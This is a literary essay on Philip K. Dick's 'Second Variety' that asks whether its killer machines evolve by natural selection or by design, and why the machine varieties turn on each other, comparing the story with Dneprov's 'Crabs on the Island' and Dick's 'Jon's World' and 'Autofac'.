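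If the four factories hardly communicate, each might be expected to number its first humanlike model I, yet the type plates that Hendricks sees are numbered I, III and IV. Either something assigns the numbers for all the factories, or Tasso is wrong about how separate they are. If the factories share records, a good plan could spread from one to another, and the plans would be reproducing in a fuller sense. But the numbers might also follow a scheme that the army set up before people left.

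### An invented example

Better claws are not by themselves evidence of either natural selection or design. For example, suppose a factory sends out 100 claws of each of three models, and a claw succeeds if it gets into a bunker. The success rates are 0.1 for model A, 0.3 for B and 0.6 for C, and the average is 0.33.

In one scenario, the factory builds each model in proportion to its success. Of the 100 claws that got in, 10 were As, 30 were Bs and 60 were Cs, so the next batch is 10% As, 30% Bs and 60% Cs. The average success rate rises to 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.46, because the best model has become more common, even though no model has improved.

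In the other version, the factory keeps making equal numbers of each model but redesigns all three, and each gains about 0.13. The average again rises to 0.46.

| Model | Share at first | Success at first | Share if output follows success | Success if output follows success | Share after redesign | Success after redesign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
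| B | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| C | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| Average | | 0.33 | | 0.46 | | 0.46 |

The gain in the first version equals the variance of the models' success rates divided by the average rate, which is 0.042 divided by 0.33, or about 0.13. If all three models had been equally good, changing their shares would have produced no gain.

A soldier in a bunker who notices only that more claws are getting in cannot tell the two versions apart. After several more batches he might, because selection among these three models can never raise the average above 0.6, the rate of the best one, whereas redesign can. But an average above 0.6 would not prove redesign if the factory sometimes made a copying error that happened to produce a better model. He would learn more by collecting wrecks, sorting them by type plate and counting them. If the weaker models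 were becoming rare, the factory would be building more of the models that succeed, whereas if every model kept its share and got better, someone or something would be improving the designs.

The Russians are in much the same position as this soldier. Klaus says each kind was better than the last and got farther into their lines, which either natural selection or design would produce. They have two type plates and a packet of blurred photographs as evidence.

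Dick gives some hints about which types survive. The small spheres still swarm around Hendricks's bunker at the end, long after better machines exist. Wounded Soldiers come out of the bunker alongside Davids, which Klaus says worked even better. Hendricks also notices more and more types, whereas in the example a factory that made more of its successful models would end up making almost nothing but Model C. This is only slight evidence against strong selection among the designs, because the small claws may be better than a David at guarding open ground, and separate factories could each keep producing their own variety whatever the others did.

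### "Crabs on the Island"

Anatoly Dneprov's *Crabs on the Island* (1958), a Soviet story published five years after Dick's, depicts a plain case of natural selection among machines. It appeared in English ten years later in *The Molecular Cafe*, an anthology from the Moscow publisher Mir. The machines' inventor, a military engineer called Cookling, lands on an equatorial island less than two miles across with an assistant, Bud, and ten crates. Seven of the crates hold only bars and lumps of iron, copper and zinc. The two men spend three days wheeling the metal around the island in a barrow. They leave some heaps with all three metals and others with only one, and Bud buries some of the pieces.

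The last crate contains a single metal crab weighing no more than ten pounds, with a mirror on its back that turns toward the sun. Bud demands to know what they are doing there, and Cookling says they have come to test Darwin's theory. Bud objects that the theory is about biology.

Dneprov's crab uses the metal to build more crabs, which do the same. The copies are not exact, and a crab that is better at getting metal can make more like itself. Once the loose metal runs out, the crabs take it from one another. Taylor and Dorin describe the result as an evolutionary arms race. Cookling hopes it will produce a better weapon, and it does, but a large crab kills him for the metal in his false teeth.

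All of Lewontin's conditions hold on the island, and Dneprov shows each of them. The scarcity of metal makes the competition fiercer, though by Lewontin's account the crabs would have evolved without it. It also doesn't matter that Cookling arranged everything, because Godfrey-Smith says the distinction between natural and artificial selection has no theoretical importance within biology, and Cookling designs only the first crab anyway.

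The idea that machines could evolve by natural selection predates 1958. Taylor and Dorin found it in "Ye Machine", a talk that the economist Alfred Marshall gave to a Cambridge discussion club in about 1867. Marshall imagined a thinking machine that could "make others like itself", with accidental differences among its descendants. Those best suited to their surroundings would find fuel most easily and keep going longest, and natural selection would then be "in full operation". So a writer needs only a sentence or two to establish that machines evolve in this way. Dick left those sentences out, perhaps because he did not care about the difference between natural selection and design.

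The two stories also differ in what the machines become good at. Dneprov's crabs get better at finding metal because they use it to build more crabs. They don't seek out people, and Cookling dies because he has metal they can use. Dick's claws get better at reaching soldiers, but as far as anyone knows, killing a soldier doesn't help a claw's design get copied. If the claws were competing to reproduce, a design that ignored the Russians and brought back scrap iron might have left more copies than a David.

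This is a good reason to doubt that the claws evolve as the crabs do. They still could if a factory built more of the models that killed successfully, much as a farmer breeds from the cows that give the most milk. But the factory would need to know which models succeed, and Dick never mentions such information.

### Klaus's remark about Lysenko

Klaus says of the ash-colored lizard, "Proves we were right. Lysenko, I mean." Lysenko, who believed that living things inherit traits their parents acquired, first became famous for a treatment of wheat. Farmers sow winter wheat in autumn because it needs a cold spell before it will flower. Lysenko moistened and chilled the seed so that they could sow it in spring. He then claimed that this treatment could change the wheat's heredity, so that its descendants would no longer need chilling. He denied that genes existed. In 1948 his views became official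 doctrine, and Soviet geneticists lost their posts. The doctrine was still official when Dick wrote the story in 1952.

A follower of Lysenko would say that the lizards turned gray from living in ash and passed the color to their young. A Darwinian would say that some lizards happened to be grayer than others and that birds ate the ones that stood out. Dick mentions birds circling over the ruins, so the story includes possible predators. Both explanations predict a gray lizard, so finding one proves neither. Klaus makes the same mistake as an observer who sees that the claws have improved and thinks he knows how it happened.

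Ironically, Klaus himself is perfectly adapted to his surroundings because a machine designed him to look like a tired conscript, which neither Lysenko's theory nor Darwin's would explain. The remark suits his disguise, since an Austrian who had spent years in the Soviet army would have heard a good deal about Lysenko. "We" naturally means the Soviet side. On a second reading, it could also be a slip by a machine talking about machines, which Klaus hurries to explain, though Dick gives no other sign that he intended this.

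Lysenko's theory fits claws better than it fits lizards. If a sphere learned to hide in the ash, a factory could copy that sphere's memory into every sphere it made afterward. The claws could still evolve by natural selection, because Lewontin's conditions allow any mechanism that makes offspring resemble their parents. Hiding would spread by natural selection if spheres that had learned to hide passed on their memories more often than spheres that had not.

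Lysenko's theory cannot explain the Wounded Soldier, because no sphere had a human form to pass on. A factory that only copied what surviving spheres had learned would have produced spheres with better habits. At some point, something in the factories had to decide to build a machine that looked like a man.

### Why design fits the story better

The human disguise is the best evidence for design. A machine that looked only half human would have been in more danger than a sphere, since the Russians shot anything they recognized as a robot and it would have been a bigger target. Most of the steps between a sphere and a David would therefore have been worse than either, and natural selection does not favor a change because it may be useful later. A designer can skip these steps by working out the whole disguise before building it. Parts of the disguises also make sense only together. David's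 thin limbs, few words and bear all suit an orphan, but none of them would be much use on a machine with treads.

The lead lining that protects claws from the tab is weaker evidence of design than it first appears, because it is a single change of material with an immediate benefit. A factory that varied its materials at random would eventually have built some claws with lead in the hull, and those claws could have killed UN soldiers as well as Russians. Selection could then have made the lining common.

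One objection to this argument is that the soldiers may have missed the failed designs. The factories could have built hundreds of unconvincing imitations of people and scrapped them underground, or the Russians could have shot them from a distance without looking closely. The soldiers in the cellar haven't seen a half-human claw, but they also didn't notice the Wounded Soldiers until a whole wing had fallen.

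Another objection is that a factory built to make projectiles could hardly design something as intricate as Tasso. In 1891 the American writer Wilford Hall made a similar argument against Darwin. He seems to have accepted that a machine might reproduce, but he said that no inventor expects one to "evolve other inventions even still more complex than itself". Taylor and Dorin reply that about fifty years later the mathematician John von Neumann showed how this could happen. In his scheme, a machine builds whatever a coded description specifies, then copies the description into the new machine. If the description changes, later generations inherit the change, and the product can be more complex than its maker. So a simple factory could build a Tasso if it had the right description. Von Neumann's scheme does not explain where the description comes from, and in the story the factories seem to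 write it themselves.

Design and natural selection can also work together. Godfrey-Smith says that selection does not require random variation, and can act on variants already biased toward useful traits. Selection then explains less, because much of the improvement came before it. For example, a factory might design four varieties of imitation human, send them all out and build more of whichever got into the most bunkers. Natural selection would explain why there were hundreds of Davids, though the David's existence would be explained by the factory's planning.

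The selection might even happen before anything was built, if a factory made random changes to thousands of plans, tested them by calculation and kept the best. In the early 1950s, when Dick was writing, the mathematician Nils Aall Barricelli was running some of the first experiments on evolution inside a computer, and Taylor and Dorin consider him one of the founders of their field. Soldiers on the battlefield could not tell a factory that worked this way from one that designed better claws by reasoning.

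The story's evidence makes self-design the more likely process. Rudi says that the machines make up new designs, Hendricks concludes the same about the bomb, and the disguises are hard to explain in any other way. Selection among the finished designs may have helped, but the only suggestion of it in the story is Klaus's wrong guess. Hendricks can still call the process evolution in the loose sense of change over generations.

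Dick never explains how a factory decides what to build next. If it made accidental changes to its plans and then built more of whatever succeeded, the claws would be evolving by natural selection, as Dneprov's crabs do. If it examined a failed claw, worked out why the Russians had shot it and changed the plans to fix the problem, that would be design. Nobody in the story has been inside a factory since the machines took over, and Tasso, the one character who might know how they work, leaves for the Moon at the end.

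## Why the machines turn on each other

In the last lines of the story, Hendricks sees that the Tassos reaching for him carry the same kind of small bomb that his companion threw at the UN bunker. With only seconds to think and no way to check, he concludes that the Second Variety made the bomb to destroy the other varieties, "Made for that end alone", and that the claws have begun to design weapons to use against each other.

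### What Hendricks knows about the bomb

He has some good evidence. The bomb stopped most of the machines at the bunker, including Davids and Wounded Soldiers, and Tasso explained that claws are delicate and the concussion had disabled them. She shot Klaus, who belonged to another variety. She had also said that each variety comes from a different factory and that the varieties don't seem to work together. The Tassos at the end carry the bomb although they have no human companion to protect or impress, so it is probably standard equipment.

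The bomb also suits the Davids as a target. One of the men in the cellar says they are "not so much when you catch them alone", but they attack by the hundred, so an enemy would need something that could disable many of them at once. A Tasso doesn't need a bomb to reach people, because people in this war hide in small groups and invite her in.

Other parts of Hendricks's reasoning are shaky. He thinks he "had been right about the bomb, after all", but Dick never shows him forming a theory about it. When Tasso told him "We designed it," he answered only that it was very useful. He counts Klaus's type among the bomb's intended targets, yet Klaus survived the blast and Tasso had to shoot him. Hendricks also can't know that the bomb is meant only for other machines. It badly injured him even though he was behind concrete columns, so a Tasso that dropped one into a crowded bunker could probably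 kill everyone inside.

One of the Wounded Soldiers stoops to pick up the bomb just before it goes off. It may intend to throw the bomb back, or it may not know what the bomb is. Such ignorance would fit Hendricks's belief that the claws are only "beginning" to arm against each other.

### Who attacks whom

Klaus, himself a claw, helps destroy other claws before Tasso does. He and Rudi shoot the David following Hendricks, and they say they have already blasted two others that day. Klaus could hardly have refused to fire with Rudi beside him. But after Rudi's death, Klaus advises Hendricks to make the men in the UN bunker show themselves before he goes down. That advice would be strange if Klaus were allied with the Davids, who keep telling Hendricks to come down the steps.

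The small claws also join the fight. They leave the Davids alone and race up the rise toward Tasso and Klaus, and a ring of them surrounds Klaus. This could be an accident. Claws track warmth, and neither Klaus nor Tasso has a tab, so the warm human disguise that fools soldiers may also have fooled these older machines.

The last scene is the best evidence against Hendricks's conclusion. Three Davids, a Wounded Soldier and two Tassos come toward him together. The Tassos, at the back, have a clear view of the machines their bombs are supposed to destroy, but they don't attack them. Davids and Wounded Soldiers also came out of the UN bunker side by side, so at least these two varieties can be together without fighting each other.

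Tasso also had a good reason to stage a fight. In the cellar the night before, she had heard about the Moon Base, and she needed Hendricks's trust to get there. At the ship, when he refused to tell her where the base was, a small claw appeared among the ruins. She shot it and said, "See?", and a minute later he was drawing her a map. She had warned him that the claws would bring reinforcements within about three hours, and the machines that arrived after she left included more Tassos.

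### The numbers on the plates

Hendricks learns from Klaus's type plate that there are at least four varieties, but the marking on the plate differs between editions. In the magazine it is IV—IV, whereas the other two plates end in V. In *The Complete Stories of Philip K. Dick Vol. 3* (1987) it is IV-V. That version also leaves out a line in which Hendricks begins to work out what the plate means: "But if Klaus wasn't the Second Variety--".

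Only the first numeral on the stamp matters to the plot. Hendricks turns pale when he sees a four where he expected a two. The second part of the stamp could mean several things.

| Meaning of the second part | If Klaus's plate reads IV—IV | If it reads IV-V |
|---|---|---|
| V is short for "Variety" | The magazine has a misprint | Klaus is simply the Fourth Variety |
| It is the total number of types | The plates disagree about the total | There are five types, and one is still unknown |
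| It is the number of a factory | Klaus comes from a different factory than the other two | All three come from one factory, so Tasso is wrong |

"Variety" is the simplest reading. The soldiers speak of "Variety One" and "Variety Three", and a typesetter who had just set IV could easily have repeated it by mistake. According to the sequel, which Dick wrote soon afterward, there were only four types, though a fifth is a tempting possibility because it would leave one more impostor at large.

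Tasso says that each variety has its own factory. The magazine's version would suggest otherwise if the second numeral stood for a factory. Wounded Soldiers and Davids would then come from the same plant, which might be why they fight together, and Klaus would be an outsider. That would help explain the infighting, but the numeral is probably a mistake. Until someone checks Dick's manuscript, which could show which version he typed, the difference between the versions is poor evidence for anything.

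### Four explanations

A reader can explain the violence between the machines in at least four ways, and each leads one to expect something different.

| Explanation | What one would expect | What fits | What doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival factories have the same goal and no common command | Fights between varieties, but not within one | Tasso's remarks about the factories; the bomb; Klaus's death | Three varieties advance together at the end |
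| The claws compete as people become scarce | More fighting as fewer people remain, especially over the last ones | Scott's remark that there is "not much game" left | About a dozen machines come for one man without a struggle |
| The claws copy human war | Weapons, sides and fighting even where nobody gains | The factories' history as weapons plants; the last line | No scene shows a claw learning to make war from people |
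| Tasso is only deceiving Hendricks | Fights only where a person can see them | The claw she shoots at the rocket; the joint advance after she leaves | The other Tassos carry bombs too |

Rivalry between factories needs explaining, because a shared goal is usually a reason to cooperate. If a factory's only aim is to kill people, it doesn't matter which variety kills them, and building a bomb to use against Davids wastes metal. Factories would conflict if each tried to increase its own kills, or if their machines removed anything in their way. Nobody in the story mentions an order to spare other claws.

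The varieties could get in each other's way. Tasso had been receiving soldiers from the Soviet bunkers in her cellar, and her plan, whatever it was, required them to stay alive for a while. Then the Davids overran the command post in a few hours. Her slower method could not work on men the Davids had already killed. A David that reached Hendricks by the fire would also have killed the one man who could lead her to the Moon. On this explanation, the varieties need not hate each other or fight all the time. They would fight when one was about to spoil another's plan. This could also explain why they walk together toward Hendricks at the end, when none of them needs him anymore. Two machines of the same variety never fight in the story, unlike the two Jessicas in *Screamers*.

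The story gives little evidence that the machines fight over people, though a scarcity of people could make such clashes more common. The soldiers often talk of the claws as hunters, and Klaus suggests that Hendricks might be a machine in disguise that came to the Soviet lines to find "some good game". But Dick never shows that a claw or a factory needs dead soldiers to keep going, as a hunter needs prey. Dneprov's crabs, by contrast, fight when the loose metal runs out because they build more crabs from it. If the claws were fighting over people, they should have fought over Hendricks, who may be the last living person for miles.

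The comparison with human war helps explain why Dick ended the story as he did more than why a factory built the bomb. The claws already imitate people, so the reader can see the machines' turn against each other, which Hendricks discovers, as the final imitation. But the claws copy people to get close to them. A factory could copy a soldier's face or give Tasso a Russian uniform without giving its machines a soldier's loyalties or quarrels.

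Every shot Tasso fires could be part of a deception. If all the varieties share one aim, reaching everyone on the Moon is worth losing dozens of Davids. Deception explains less well why the other Tassos have the bomb, unless their factory meant it for use against people or for more deceptions of this kind. A scene of the claws with no human present to fool would settle the question, but "Second Variety" doesn't have one, though Dick wrote one for the sequel.

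### What became of the claws in "Jon's World"

"Jon's World" (1954) takes place long after the war, when people are returning from the Moon to rebuild an Earth still covered in ash. Caleb Ryan, an official, and Kastner, a businessman, travel back in a time ship to collect the papers of Schonerman, the scientist who invented the claws' artificial brain. They want to build robots that can work the land.

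On the way they stop to look at the war. From the air they see fifty or sixty identical Wounded Soldiers limping along a road on identical crutches. A group of slender women in uniform, also identical, comes down a slope toward them. The Soldiers scatter and one starts shooting. A woman throws something from her belt, and a cloud of white light spreads over the road. Ryan recognizes "some kind of concussion bomb".

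The sequel dramatizes Hendricks's last thought. The Tassos use the bomb on another variety, with nobody on the ground to deceive. Ryan says that fighting between claws became the major part of the war. Dick evidently wanted this infighting to be real, and he had very little time to change his mind after finishing the first story.

According to the sequel, a few claws reached the Moon, but people had already identified the four types and were ready for them. The claws wiped out everyone left on Earth, while a few dozen million people survived on the Moon. In the end no claws remained. *Jon's World*, a page on The World Dick Made, a site about Dick's fiction, summarizes this as the claws "fighting and destroying themselves". The story doesn't say what destroyed the last one, but Ryan calls it "a good thing" for people that the claws turned on each other. So Hendricks is right about the bomb,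 and giving Tasso the rocket is less disastrous than he fears.

The sequel, "Jon's World", doesn't explain why the varieties fight. It is good evidence of how Dick developed the idea, but weaker evidence of what the machines are doing in "Second Variety". The novelist Norman Spinrad, who introduced the collected edition, calls the connections between the two stories "rather tenuous" and says Dick did not try to write a consistent future history.

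"Jon's World" also casts doubt on Leone's excuse that the Russians would have invented the claws if the Americans had not. Ryan and Kastner accidentally kill Schonerman while stealing his papers, which changes history. Ryan wonders whether someone else will make the same discovery, but nobody does. An English physicist designs robot mines, but they can't repair themselves, and the government drops the project. The war ends after a counterrevolution in the Soviet Union. In the old history, the claws' war with one another saved the people on the Moon but left the Earth a desert. When the travelers return to their own time in the new history, they find fields, parks and people strolling about in robes.

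### What the factories fight over in "Autofac"

Dick returned to warring machines in "Autofac" (1955), this time giving them a clear reason to fight. A network of automatic factories, set up during a war, is using up the planet's minerals to supply the survivors with food and goods. People want to run things for themselves, but the factories will not shut down until someone else is producing the same goods, which nobody can do because the factories control all the equipment. The story's text is on *Autofac (short story)*, a page of a fan-run encyclopedia on Fandom.

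In Dick's "Autofac," the factories at first ignore one another. O'Neill and Morrison watch from a helicopter as one factory's search party meets a line of ore carts from another. The searchers turn slightly and go on. "It's like each doesn't exist for the other," Morrison complains. The varieties that come over the ash toward Hendricks might be similar. They could be walking together without being allies, because none of them has a reason to stop another.

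In Dick's "Autofac", O'Neill provokes two automated factories into fighting over tungsten. He learns that the Detroit and Pittsburgh factories are both short of it, and has the settlements collect every scrap they can find, including surgical tools and parts of electrical switches. He leaves the heap where the factories' territories overlap, at the same distance from each. Pittsburgh's machines find it first and start carting it away, but a machine from Detroit rams the leading cart. Both factories send reinforcements, bring out guns and line up allies, and all deliveries to people stop.

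This supports the idea that rival factories can fight without hatred or any wish to imitate people. They need only a task they cannot abandon and something they can't both have. Dick describes them as "in the grip of inflexible directives", much as Klaus describes the claws as inflexible machines with one purpose. The comparison is limited, though, because the factories need tungsten to do their work, and nothing in "Second Variety" plays quite the same part.

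Thirteen months later, a flying bomb from San Francisco destroys the Kansas City factory with a trick similar to the Davids'. It waits until the factory opens its entrance for one of its own battered ore carts, then follows the cart inside and explodes. O'Neill's plan appears to have worked, but the people have lost their supply of food, clothing and tools, and their settlement has decayed. O'Neill's wife, Judith, remarks that some of the bombs the factories developed were better than anything people had in their own war.

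O'Neill and Morrison find a deep level of the factory still running and sending out metal seeds that grow into miniature factories. The World Dick Made's *Autofac* concludes that these will presumably take over the whole earth. The machines' war destroys them in "Jon's World", but in "Autofac" it leaves people poorer and the machines spreading.

### The last thought

Hendricks feels "a little better" as the Tassos reach for him, and Dick calls his last thought "ironic". He has some reason for comfort. If the claws destroy each other, they may not inherit the Earth, and some of the people still alive in Canada and South America might outlast them. Ryan takes this view in "Jon's World", with hindsight.

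The thought is also a bitter joke about Hendricks's prediction, because the first sign of the claws' "real potentialities" is another weapon. This would not have surprised Rudi. Hendricks is pleased because the race that comes after man may be no wiser than man.

Spinrad doesn't discuss the last lines, but his introduction suggests a way to read them. He describes Dick's robot weapons as moving toward "baleful anti-empathetic pseudo-life", and says that for Dick, empathy is what ultimately separates humans from machines. On that view, the claws that make war on each other have picked up one of the worst human habits but nothing that might make up for it, so they don't become more human. T. S. Miller, who calls the story's coda grim, also seems closer to the dark reading than to the hopeful one.

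The dark reading fits "Second Variety" better. Hendricks took comfort in the claws before, when he thought they were winning the war, and by the next evening they had killed his men. A war among the varieties might also produce deadlier machines, as it does in "Autofac". It would come too late to save Hendricks, and it would not help the Moon Base either, at least at first, because the Tasso on her way there will find no other variety to fight.
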